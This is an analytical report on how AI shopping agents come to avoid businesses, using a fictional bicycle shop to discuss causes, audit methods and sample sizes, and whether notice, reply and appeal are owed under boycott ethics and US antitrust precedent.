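# Notice, right of reply and appeal for businesses avoided by AI consumer agents

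## How AI agents come to avoid a business

An AI consumer agent is an AI system that searches, compares, recommends or buys on a person's behalf. Shoppers describe what they want in ordinary language, and the agent compares the shops that sell it, then either suggests a few options or places the order. The operator is the company that offers the agent to users and sets its policies. The model developer is the company that trained the agent's language model. One company may be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

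In this report, an AI agent avoids a business when it leaves the business out, ranks it lower, warns against it or refuses to buy from it. Much of this is a harmless result of choosing between shops, as when one is too expensive or can't deliver in time. But an agent may also avoid a business because of an allegation, which here means a claim that the business did something wrong, as distinct from a judgement on price, quality or fit. Some allegations are false. If the business receives no sign that it is being avoided, the avoidance is a silent exclusion, and the business has no occasion to defend itself. Should the business be told the reason, and be able to contest it and have errors corrected? If so, who should be responsible for this?

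### What agents can do, and how many people use them

Agents that complete purchases for ordinary consumers are very new. In June 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that a speaker on an industry panel had said customers could not easily get an agent to finish a purchase, citing security protocols, missing standards and retailers' efforts to keep agents out. By then, OpenAI had pulled back from Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside a chat.

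In September Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that soon topped the App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. On 1 October *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Muse would be able to buy from stores that use Shopify, the software behind many small online shops. In November OpenAI announced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets.

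Many people ask AI systems for shopping advice. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Clicking through from an AI system to a shop is rarer but growing fast. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), such visits to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, and these visitors were 72% more likely to buy than visitors from other channels, up from 17% a year earlier. Even so, Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

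Orders that an agent itself places are rarer still. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05 per cent of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Forter, a fraud-prevention company that screens orders for a large network of merchants, found agents placing 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026), but the multiple is that large partly because the earlier figure was close to zero. At the end of 2026, then, most shops that an agent avoids lose mainly recommendations and clicks, and only a few completed orders.

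### One request, from instruction to payment

Suppose a parent asks an agent for a geared bicycle for a nine-year-old, under $250, to arrive before a birthday in two weeks. Northgate Cycles, a fictional online shop, is among the shops that stock one.

An agent starts from the user's instruction, which usually contains more than a product specification. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) points out that a useful request also describes the buyer, such as a graduate student who needs headphones for the bus and the library and would rather not spend much. This description affects which questions the agent asks and which products it favours, so two parents who want the same bicycle may be sent to different shops. A good agent also asks about what the user left out. Visa (2026) built a benchmark to test this skill, in which the model must find out what the shopper needs before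 it buys and must decline to buy if nothing fits. Across 22 models and 15 shopping tasks, the pass rate was 57.2%, with the best models at 82.2% and the worst at 28.9%. Many shops must therefore lose sales because an agent misunderstood the shopper, even when it had formed no view of the shop.

The next step is retrieval, which fetches web pages or records at the time of the request and gives them to the model. For the bicycle, these might be search results, shops' product pages, reviews, delivery terms and news about the sellers. The agent can do this while the user is elsewhere. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes how Muse goes on comparing options after the user closes the app. The search is never complete. A retail analyst quoted in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) calls it a misconception that AI "somehow sees everything";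 it gives the best answer it can find quickly. If retrieval misses Northgate's pages, no later step can bring the shop back into consideration.

The agent draws up a shortlist from what it has fetched. It drops the bicycles that cost too much or would arrive late, and ranks the rest on what it has gathered about the goods and the sellers. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, notes that agents can sift thousands of reviews and check terms of service for unfavourable small print, which few human shoppers would do for a child's bicycle. The agent then chooses one, or shows the user two or three candidates, perhaps with a warning about one of them.

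Some agents pay through a commerce protocol, a technical standard by which the shop hands its checkout to the agent. Others use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, filling the basket and typing in the address. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders Forter counted went through shops' own pages, up from 15% in early September, before Muse arrived. Muse needs the user's separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the store and saved a card. This protects the parent from buying an unwanted bicycle, but it does little for Northgate if the agent has already dropped it, because the parent is approving a purchase from the chosen shop and may never see the names of the others.

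### Six causes of avoidance

A business sees only that an order does not come, whatever caused the agent to avoid it. What the business could usefully say in reply depends on the cause. An allegation found by retrieval is always an accusation, a technical failure never is, and a user's instruction, an operator's policy, a note in memory or a preference learned in training may be one, depending on its content.

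An agent may avoid a business because its user told it to. A parent might tell the agent never to use a certain shop again because the last parcel came late, as any customer is free to do. Other instructions are ethical. Many people already choose fair-trade coffee or cruelty-free cosmetics, as Bartholomew observes, and a blog essay, *Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work*, argues that agents will make such choices far easier because they can do the reading that shoppers have no time for. A rule such as "no firms that mistreat their workers" names no particular firm, so the agent has to decide which firms break it. Each time it decides that one does, it makes a finding of fact about that firm on the user's behalf, perhaps on thin evidence. The essay also predicts that once agents reward openness, a firm's failure to disclose will count against it. A small shop could then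 lose customers over a suspicion that no one had ever voiced.

An operator's policy or block list reaches much further, because it applies to every user of the agent. An operator might exclude a class of goods without accusing any business, or it might list a particular shop as a suspected fraud. A single listing can matter because the market is concentrated. In the last week of November, Meta's Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network, so a shop on Meta's block list could lose around half of this trade.

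An agent may avoid a business because it has retrieved a news report, review or forum post that alleges wrongdoing. The source, meaning whoever published or supplied the information, may be wrong. Or the source may be right, but the agent may misread the information or attach it to the wrong business. Businesses have already gone to court over mistakes of this kind.

Agent memory consists of notes that an agent stores from earlier sessions and uses in later ones. Memory is rarely the original reason an agent avoids a business, because a note records something that the user said or that the agent once found. But a note can remain in memory after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the agent noted in March that a shop had cheated customers, based on a newspaper story that the paper withdrew in April. If the agent consults its note in May without fetching the story again, it will still avoid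 the shop. Unlike a note about service, such as "delivered late twice", this note makes an allegation whose source has been withdrawn.

A preference learned in training is harder to identify, because it may not be written down anywhere. Alavi and Nozari cite several studies that found systematic biases in how agents buy, with patterns that vary from model to model. Most of these biases don't stem from an accusation against a business. A model may favour a large chain merely because the chain's name appeared more often in its training text. But years of bad press in that text could bias a model against a firm, and the firm would then be harmed by an accusation without being able to point to any page or note as the cause.

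Last, the agent may be unable to read the shop's site or complete its checkout. Agents that browse a shop's pages resemble the automated traffic that security software blocks, and Forter warns merchants that challenging all such traffic also turns away customers who shop through agents. Prices and stock levels that software cannot parse have a similar effect, and agents that pay through a protocol can buy only from shops that support it. Forter has an interest in stressing these problems because it sells services to merchants who have them, but they are the easiest cause to rule out and the one that a shop can mostly fix alone. These failures differ from cases where a retailer shuts agents out on purpose. NPR reports that Amazon blocks Muse because, Amazon says, Meta gave no warning of its plans and the agents did not identify themselves.

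### What happens to Northgate Cycles

Northgate sells $3 million of bicycles and parts a year, $600,000 of it through agents. An unrelated firm with a similar name once paid a fine for refusing customers because of their race. When agents research Northgate, they find reports of that fine and mistake one firm for the other. The reports are accurate, and users are entitled to avoid shops that discriminate. The only error is the agents' own confusion of the two firms.

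The confusion cuts Northgate's selection rate, the share of comparable shopping tasks in which an agent picks the business, from 12% to 6%. At $250 an order, close to the average Forter reports for agents' purchases of physical goods, a 12% rate on 20,000 comparable requests a year brings 2,400 orders worth $600,000. At 6%, the same requests bring 1,200 orders, and Northgate loses $300,000 in annual sales, a tenth of its turnover. At a 30% margin, that is $90,000 a year, or $7,500 a month.

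Even before the halving, agents passed Northgate over in 88 of every 100 requests for ordinary reasons, so no single lost order proves that they are avoiding it. The calculation also assumes that none of the lost customers finds the shop another way. Northgate's 20% share of sales through agents is well above most retailers' share in 2026. If agents brought in 1% of its sales, the same halving would cost it $375 a month, barely enough to pay for a lawyer's letter.

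### Notice, right of reply, appeal and correction

Four safeguards might help a business in this position. One is notice, which means telling the business that agents are avoiding it and why. Northgate would receive a message that agents are passing it over because of a fine for racial discrimination. Without that message, the owner sees weaker sales and may cut prices, which would not address the cause.

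A right of reply is the chance to answer an allegation and have the answer considered or shown beside it. Northgate would need only a company registration showing that it is a different firm from the one in the reports. A shop that agents avoid because its checkout fails has no allegation to answer, but it would benefit greatly from notice of the fault.

An appeal is a new decision by someone who did not make the first one. If the operator's complaints desk read Northgate's registration papers and kept the warning, a second review by the same desk would not be an appeal.

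Correction means removing or amending a false allegation wherever agents may draw on it. This is difficult for Northgate because the original reports were accurate, so their publisher has nothing to withdraw. The mistake may be in the notes of thousands of users' agents, or on web pages that repeated an agent's answer, and an agent that searches again can make the same mistake from those reports.

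## How a business can find out that agents avoid it

An agent that drops Northgate from a shortlist after reading about the other firm's fine may never have opened Northgate's website. In that case the site records no visit or abandoned basket, and the owner has only the sales figures to go by. Northgate loses about 23 orders a week because of the confusion. If every order were worth $250, the shop would normally take about 230 orders a week, and chance alone would often move that number by 15 in either direction. Bicycle sales also vary with the season, the weather and rivals' discounts, so the owner could lose a tenth of the shop's trade for months and blame one of these instead.

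A drop in traffic is easier to see when it affects only one channel. In *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog* (2026), a post on Shopify's developer forum, a US motorcycle parts shop reports that ChatGPT sent it 3 to 11 visits a day until 24 July 2026 and almost none in the following month. Its other channels were healthy, and Shopify's readiness checks found no fault. The shop knew the day the visits fell but still had to ask on the forum how to find the cause. A drop this abrupt looks more like a technical fault or a change of policy than a spreading rumour, but visit counts can't establish the cause.

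The owner of Northgate could ask an agent for a child's bicycle and see whether the shop comes up, but one answer means very little because recommendations vary so much. Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which tracks AI answers, had 600 volunteers put 12 requests for recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Some lists had two or three names and others ten or more, MediaPost reports, and two lists in the same order turned up only about once in 1,000 runs. Even ten failures in a row would be almost no evidence that agents avoid the shop. At its normal selection rate of 12%, Northgate would miss out ten times in a row 28% of the time, and at half that rate, 6%, it would do so 54% of the time.

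This variation can hide a tendency that many shoppers' agents share. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that human shoppers err in different directions, whereas agents built on one model repeat the same bias across millions of purchases. Affonso's evidence is a simulation with the biases built in, and the SparkToro results count against the claim that the same input reliably gives the same output. But even when single answers vary a lot, their average can be stable, and an audit can measure it.

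### What experiments show about agents' choices

An agent can pass over a seller every time without having read anything bad about it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online marketplace called ACES, in which an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one. They took the listings from Amazon and shuffled their positions between runs. The agents never chose the staplers from Amazon Basics or Arrow. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, put one real skincare brand beside nine invented ones with the same price, rating and ingredients, and three language models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

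The name decided the outcome there because the models had no other information to use. Chu and Hou estimate that in head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. Wording could also exclude a seller. When some of the invented brands claimed to have clinical evidence, the models recommended none of the others in 1,414 trials. Northgate could therefore disappear from agents' answers just because its rivals had rewritten their product pages.

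To separate the influences on a choice, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random arrangements for each of eight kinds of product, varying position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a model that gives each listing $j$ a score $U_j$ and sets the chance that the agent picks it at

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

Because the features were assigned at random, the change in score associated with each one measures its own effect. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick products further to the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being picked from 10% to between 15% and 20%,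 depending on the model. Effects this large could halve Northgate's selection rate even if nobody had made an allegation against it, so an audit has to hold these features constant.

Results for one agent may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a certain Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. A single model's choices can also change abruptly. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted between products, and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A shop whose orders fall on the day of a model update should consider the update as a possible cause before considering a rumour.

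Reputation is closer to Northgate's problem. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content that differed only in the name of the source. The names affected the models' choices, and the effect depended on context. The models picked the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics, but only 51% of the time for groceries. In a further test with real news stories on 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names changed which stories the models picked, and an instruction to be unbiased did little to prevent this. The models also tended to treat different forms of a source's name alike if they looked alike. A shop could therefore plausibly inherit the reputation of a firm with a similar name, although the paper compared different names for the same organisation and did not test unrelated firms.

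How often an agent chooses a shop may not show how strongly a piece of information affects that choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one of them and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested seven models on headphones and coffee machines over 113,472 trials. With GPT-4o, six of the added sentences each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price premium they could support ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same method could measure the discount needed to offset an allegation. Two rumours might each reduce Northgate's selection rate to zero, but a $5 discount might offset one while a $50 discount failed to offset the other.

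Buecheler and colleagues also came close to testing how agents respond to bad news. They described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which mean the same thing. GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3% higher for the favourable wording, whereas the wording made no difference to Llama-3.3-70B's choices. But a return rate isn't an accusation, and the researchers in the four studies, which tested listings, brands, sources and selling points, never told an agent that a seller had done something wrong. The results show that small differences in what an agent reads can halve or double a product's share, but not how often agents avoid businesses over allegations or how many of those allegations are false. Most of the models are also older than those shoppers were using at the end of 2026. Northgate therefore needs its own test.

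### An audit, step by step

Before paying for a full audit, Northgate can ask several agents what they know about the shop. *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* describes how the marketing agency Seer Interactive did this for itself in May and June 2026. Over about five weeks, it put 1,562 questions to six AI systems and collected 28,123 answers. The answers it did get were mostly right. If an agent brings up the fine, Northgate has a strong lead at little cost. If no agent mentions it, the owner still needs to watch agents shop, because Khan and colleagues found that the preferences models state often differ from the ones they act on.

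The audit compares how often an agent picks the same shop under its own name and under a name with no history. Northgate begins by writing requests that its stock can satisfy, such as the parent's. It should vary the wording, since Buecheler and colleagues found that rephrasing the task moved some of their price premiums by up to eight points. Before the first run, it should also settle the requests, the competing shops and the rule for counting a win, so that it isn't tempted to drop requests that give awkward results.

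For each request, the agent receives a list of eight shops with their bicycles, prices and delivery times. One of these shops is called Northgate Cycles in half of the runs and has a neutral name in the other half. To find neutral names, Chu and Hou generated candidates, then discarded any with more than 100 Google results and any that the models recognised. An agent might still distrust a shop it can find nothing about, which would hide part of the damage that the reports do to Northgate. Using several neutral names, along with the name of a small real shop that has a clean record, would show whether obscurity affects the result.

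Each name must appear in every position on the list equally often, because models can favour an option for its position. GPT-4o chose the first of two options in 56.3% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time. This model would have seemed fair from the averages alone, because each product came first in half the trials and so was chosen in about half. Northgate should therefore check the results by position as well as overall.

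Every run needs a new session so that one answer can't influence the next. The auditor should record which pages the agent fetched, whether it mentioned Northgate, whether it gave a warning and which shop it picked.

If Northgate does worse under its own name, the auditor repeats the comparison with retrieval and memory switched on and off to find out why. The invented results below are what Northgate would see if reports of the other firm's fine were the only cause.

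| Setting | Own name | Neutral name | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval off, memory off | 12% | 12% | The model did not learn to avoid the name in training |
| Retrieval on, memory off | 6% | 12% | Something the agent fetches puts it off |
| Retrieval on, memory off, auditor removes reports of the fine | 12% | 12% | Those reports are the cause |
| Retrieval off, memory on, after an earlier session that found the reports | 6% | 12% | The agent's notes carry the mistake forward |

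Removing the reports is the most informative of these changes, because only removing particular pages can distinguish the effect of the mistaken identity from that of a deserved bad review. Switching on retrieval exposes the agent to everything about Northgate at once, including genuine complaints from its customers. The memory test can establish that a note is enough to keep the agent away, but the auditor can run it only on test accounts, so they can't learn how many shoppers' agents hold such a note.

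If the shop does worse under its own name even with retrieval and memory off, the cause may be training or a rule the operator added. Running the same model outside the operator's app can help tell these apart, because the operator's rules would be absent. But a broken checkout would hurt the shop equally under both names. To detect it, the owner can tell an agent to buy a particular bicycle from Northgate and see where it gets stuck.

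The auditor should also let agents find shops for themselves, as they do for real customers. In a small test by Chu and Hou, a search step chose which of ten products the model would see. When the model saw all ten, it always recommended the famous brand, provided that no rival had added persuasive claims. When it saw only five, the famous brand was never among them, so the model never recommended it. An auditor who had not recorded which products the search returned could easily have mistaken this for bias against the brand in the model itself.

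Consumer apps may not let an outsider switch off retrieval or memory. A developer interface, which gives software direct access to a model, offers more control. However, Search Engine Land lists as an open question whether its answers match those that real users see, so Northgate should repeat its most important comparison in the app itself.

### How many runs Northgate needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that the audit has to detect. For two selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, a standard formula gives the number of runs under each name:

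$$n = \frac{\left(z_a\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_b\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Setting $z_a$ to 1.96 gives 5% significance, meaning that if the name made no difference, the audit would wrongly report a difference about once in 20 attempts. Setting $z_b$ to 0.84 gives 80% power, so the audit would detect a real fall from 12% to 6% four times in five. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance, the first if both names had the same rate and the second if the rates differed.

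For Northgate, $p_1$ is 0.12, $p_2$ is 0.06 and $\bar{p}$ is 0.09. The top of the fraction is about 1.28 and the bottom is 0.0036, so Northgate needs about 356 runs under each name, or 712 in all. It could then expect the agent to pick the shop about 43 times under the neutral name and 21 times under its own. With only 50 runs under each name, it would expect 6 picks and 3, and would detect the halving less than a fifth of the time. Smaller effects need far more runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 12% from 9% would take about 1,640 runs under each name.

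The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Repeated runs of the same request aren't independent, because an agent that finds Northgate's bicycle unsuitable once will probably find it unsuitable again. Buecheler and colleagues point out that their huge number of trials covers only six product pairs per category. The usual correction multiplies the number of runs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same request.

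If Northgate runs 20 requests 18 times each and the correlation is 0.1, the correction is 2.7, which raises the requirement from 356 runs to about 960 under each name. Northgate can't meet it by repeating the same 20 requests, because at this correlation no number of repeats can provide more information than 200 independent runs. It needs about 54 different requests, each run 18 times. Giving both names the same requests in the same positions reduces the problem, since a request that suits the shop badly will lower both rates.

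Testing many agents also raises the chance of a false alarm. If Northgate tests five agents in four settings each, it makes 20 comparisons. With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% even if the name never mattered. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each comparison at the 0.25% level. That takes about 680 runs under each name, before any allowance for dependence. A small shop would do better to test only the one or two agents that matter most to its trade.

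### Logs, customers and visibility reports

Server logs record requests to the shop's own website. They are the best evidence of a technical problem because they can show that an agent opened a product page and left, or failed repeatedly at the checkout. They are much weaker evidence that agents are avoiding the shop because of an allegation. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person, and one that rejected Northgate after reading only a news site leaves no entry.

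Customers can sometimes tell a business about a problem that doesn't appear in its logs. Wolf River Electric, a solar company that later sued Google, learned of its problem from customers who had cancelled. Northgate could write to regular customers who have stopped buying and ask whether an AI system had warned them about the shop. The letter should not mention the fine, to avoid spreading the mistake. The shop can reach only people whose contact details it has, which rules out a parent whose agent never mentioned the shop.

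Search companies have begun to publish some of the missing figures. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes new reports on how often its AI features display links to a site, with the pages, countries and dates involved. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that in early November Google had nothing to announce about further data, although a UK compliance date was approaching. By 1 December, Google had added clicks and planned to add a site's share of AI impressions, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). That share could help Northgate distinguish a loss of visibility from a general fall in demand for bicycles.

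These figures don't show why a shop has become less visible. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines an impression as the display of a link to the site, so a link in a warning about Northgate would count the same as one in a recommendation. If the warning linked only to a newspaper's report of the fine, Northgate's figures would not include it.

Microsoft's report for website owners offers a better clue. It covers citations in Microsoft's Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some partners' products. It also lists "grounding queries", which are the phrases the AI used to retrieve the pages it cited, according to Practical Ecommerce. If Copilot had searched for "Northgate Cycles discrimination fine" and then cited Northgate's own site, the owner might see that phrase and guess that agents were avoiding the shop because of the fine. But the owner can't tell Copilot's citations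 from the partners' or find out who the partners are. According to Practical Ecommerce, OpenAI shares such data for ChatGPT only with publishers that have licensed their content to it. For shops on Shopify, OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* directs questions about eligibility and order attribution to Shopify's guidance.

### What only the operator can see

Northgate knows how many orders it received but not how many shoppers asked for a bicycle it could have supplied, so it can't calculate its real selection rate. An operator that keeps records of its agent's sessions can calculate it. The operator can also look up which shops the agent considered before making the shortlist, which pages it fetched and which notes it consulted. The records may include the reason the agent gave for dropping Northgate, although that may not be the real reason.

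The operator can also search for the same mistake across all its users. It could count the sessions in which the agent fetched reports of the fine while considering Northgate, then rerun a sample of them without those reports. It could also search stored notes for the shop's name and check its block list, which no outside test can reliably reveal. Northgate's audit might prove that its name halves its chances of being chosen in a test, but the shop depends on the operator to learn how many real customers it has lost this way.

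## When an avoided business is owed an explanation

An operator that searched its records might find that Northgate loses hundreds of orders a year because of reports about another firm's fine. That finding alone would not oblige the operator to tell Northgate. People often avoid shops without saying why, and an operator could argue that its agent only does the same on their behalf.

### The case against any duty

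A parent who hears that a bicycle shop discriminates can buy elsewhere without telling the owner why. The owner had no right to the sale and so is owed no explanation for losing it, even if the parent has confused two shops. A duty to explain would also intrude on shoppers, whose reasons may reveal their religion, their politics or how little they have to spend.

Shoppers may also act together. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants in a boycott led by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The merchants sued over their lost earnings and won in the state courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* explains that the peaceful boycott was a protected form of expression. The organisers had allegedly threatened people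 who broke the boycott, and the Court still allowed claims for losses caused by violence.

If one parent may avoid a shop without giving a reason, and a whole county may do so together, it is hard to see why using software should create a duty to give one. A parent could ask a friend to choose the bicycle, and nobody thinks the friend should write to the shops that weren't chosen. A duty to explain every rejection would also teach businesses very little. Northgate's owner would receive 17,600 letters a year about requests the business had lost for ordinary reasons.

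These arguments defend the shopper better than the operator. *Claiborne* limits what courts may do to people who boycott. It does not settle what boycotters morally owe the business, or the separate legal question of whether an AI company can claim similar protection for its model's output. The merchants in Claiborne County also knew why they were losing trade, because the boycotters wanted change and had set out their demands. A merchant who thought the accusation unfair could answer it, but Northgate cannot, because it does not know that it has been accused.

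### Where an agent differs from a shopper

Northgate loses one order through a parent's confusion and 1,200 a year through the agents' confusion. But scale alone can't create a duty. A restaurant critic also steers thousands of people and need not consult the restaurants first. The critic does publish the verdict, though, so the restaurant can read and dispute it. An agent gives its verdict to one user at a time, or to nobody if it drops the shop before drawing up the shortlist.

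Whether a business is owed an explanation also depends on why the agent avoided it. Northgate can compare its prices with its rivals', so it doesn't need to be told that it is expensive. It can't discover an accusation that way, although the accused is often the party best placed to disprove one. Nobody else has much reason to look up Northgate's registration papers. The line between an accusation and a judgement on quality isn't always clear. One angry review may both complain about quality ("the brakes failed within a week") and allege wrongdoing ("the shop knew the brakes would fail").

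It is harder to claim that an agent only carries out the shopper's will when the shopper doesn't know which businesses it avoids. *Dissidents and Innocents*, a paper on the political philosophy of boycotts, argues that simple boycotts are easy to justify because participants are using their own freedoms of speech and association. Boycotts are harder to justify when they coerce members of the boycotting group who disagree with the reason for the boycott. An agent doesn't coerce the parent, who can still buy from Northgate's website, but a parent who doesn't know that the agent has dropped Northgate has no chance to disagree. If the operator put Northgate on a block list, every user would be taking part in a boycott, most of them without knowing it.

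Some parents may have told their agents to avoid shops that discriminate, but the agent decides whether Northgate is one of them. When the agent gets this wrong, it fails the parent as well as the shop, because it rules out a suitable bicycle for a reason the parent would reject on learning the facts. Citing the user's wishes is therefore a good answer to a shop's complaint if the user named the shop, but a poor one if the agent singled it out by mistake.

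### Boycotts as vigilantism and as punishment

Philosophers disagree about whether even human shoppers should follow some procedure before using their purchases against a firm. *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?*, from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre on democracy and development, raises the question of whether consumers who may press companies to cut carbon emissions may also press pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill, or Walmart not to sell books they find offensive. People can use buying power for bad causes as well as good ones, and the rich have more of it.

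Waheed Hussain (2012), in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?*, argued that such pressure can conflict with democracy. As Matsuo (2023) explains, Hussain separates buying on price and quality from buying that aims at social change. Consumers who want social change become vigilantes when they use private purchases to drive out whatever they consider unjust, much as a mob might punish someone without a trial. To avoid this, Hussain says, they should act as if they were preparing a law. They must respect basic liberties, appeal to a reasonable idea of the common good and leave alone matters that the democratic process has already settled. Their campaign must be representative, open to argument and aimed at bringing the issue before the legislature. These conditions don't apply to people who buy on price and quality.

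An agent that drops Northgate would fail most of them. It doesn't represent anyone's considered opinion about how to treat firms that discriminate, and it doesn't bring the issue before a legislature. The law has also already dealt with the matter, since it forbids shops from turning customers away because of their race, and the other firm paid its fine. If agents avoid even the right firm for years afterwards, they add a penalty that no legislature or court chose.

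But Hussain's conditions may not apply to agents, because they govern attempts to change how firms behave. A firm can't change its behavior in response to an exclusion it doesn't know about, and most parents who ask an agent for a bicycle are not trying to change society. If so, the conditions would restrict a public campaign, which the business can see and answer, but not an agent that gives the business no chance to respond.

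Fink and Schubert argue in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* that the distinction is incoherent, that Hussain's own arguments don't support it and that it has counterintuitive consequences. Northgate's case supports their doubts about relying on motives. The shop loses $300,000 whether parents want to punish discrimination or merely want a seller who won't cause trouble. A user may also mix the two motives by asking an agent for "a good bike from a decent shop". It is easier to ask what ground the agent acted on than what motive lay behind it, and Northgate can show only the ground to be false.

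MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism. They compare it to other ways people try to improve the world, such as political activism, volunteering and giving money. Nobody expects volunteers to consult a representative sample of the public first, and if the comparison holds, consumers need not either. Hussain's conditions would also restrict consumers most where boycotts may be most useful. Matsuo describes the hope that consumers can act where national governments struggle to regulate firms that operate across borders, and defends a "restrained vigilantism" against Hussain. The philosopher Caleb Pickard likewise argues that consumers have broad permission to buy for moral reasons.

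These replies are a good defence of boycotting a guilty firm. But MacDonald and Barry have in mind threats to withhold custom in response to wrongful conduct, and Northgate has done nothing wrong. Someone who is free to act without waiting for a legislature can still have a duty to check the facts. So one can reject all of Hussain's conditions and still think that Northgate should have a chance to reply.

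Linda Radzik (2017) argues in *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* that whether a boycott is justified depends partly on whether the boycotters only want to keep out of someone else's wrongdoing or are punishing the wrongdoer. Punishment is harder to justify, because those who punish must choose the right target and impose no more than the wrong deserves. Northgate is the wrong target, and nobody has decided how large its penalty should be or when it should end. Staff may also bear part of the penalty. *Business response to ethical consumerism* notes that lower-paid employees may be among those a boycott harms most. A shop that loses a tenth of its sales may well let a mechanic go.

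Yet punishing someone normally means intending to make them suffer for a wrong. A parent who sees only a shortlist has no such intention, and it is hard to describe an agent as punishing a shop when it reads a news report and moves on to the next one. Radzik's idea better fits an operator that keeps a block list of firms it believes have mistreated people. That operator has chosen which firms to block and knows they will lose trade, so it should be ready to tell them why.

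### How US courts treated exclusion by powerful private bodies

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on private telephone wires to members of the New York Stock Exchange. The firms dealt in unlisted securities, which had no central trading place, so they needed other dealers' quotes immediately. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires, without warning Silver. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange's policy was not to disclose the reason. According to the firms, one of them soon stopped operating and the other survived on a much smaller scale.

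In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Exchange. The Court treated the disconnection as a group boycott, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, would ordinarily forbid without any inquiry into its effects. The Exchange argued that another statute required it to police its members' dealings to protect investors from unreliable brokers. The Court accepted that aim but held that it didn't justify refusing to tell Silver the charges or hear a reply. The Court reasoned that a body that has to state its charges will make fewer that it can't support, and that the reply will often rebut information that came from only one side.

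Both reasons apply to AI agents. Northgate could correct the mistake at once by showing its papers, and an operator that had to state its grounds would have to look at the reports, which are about another firm. The Exchange had also objected that giving reasons might expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The Court answered that defamation law already protects some such communications, and that the Exchange could limit a hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. An operator could similarly write to Northgate privately, without spreading the allegation further.

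Silver's position also resembles Northgate's because the Exchange's members had never discussed whether to cut Silver off. When they joined, they agreed to obey whatever orders the Exchange might later give, and the Court held that this blanket agreement did not excuse the boycott. Users who accept an operator's terms have given equally little thought to Northgate. But the members were traders who had to obey, whereas parents can ignore their agent's advice. The section of the Sherman Act at issue also covers only joint action, so it may not cover an operator that decides alone which shops its agent will recommend.

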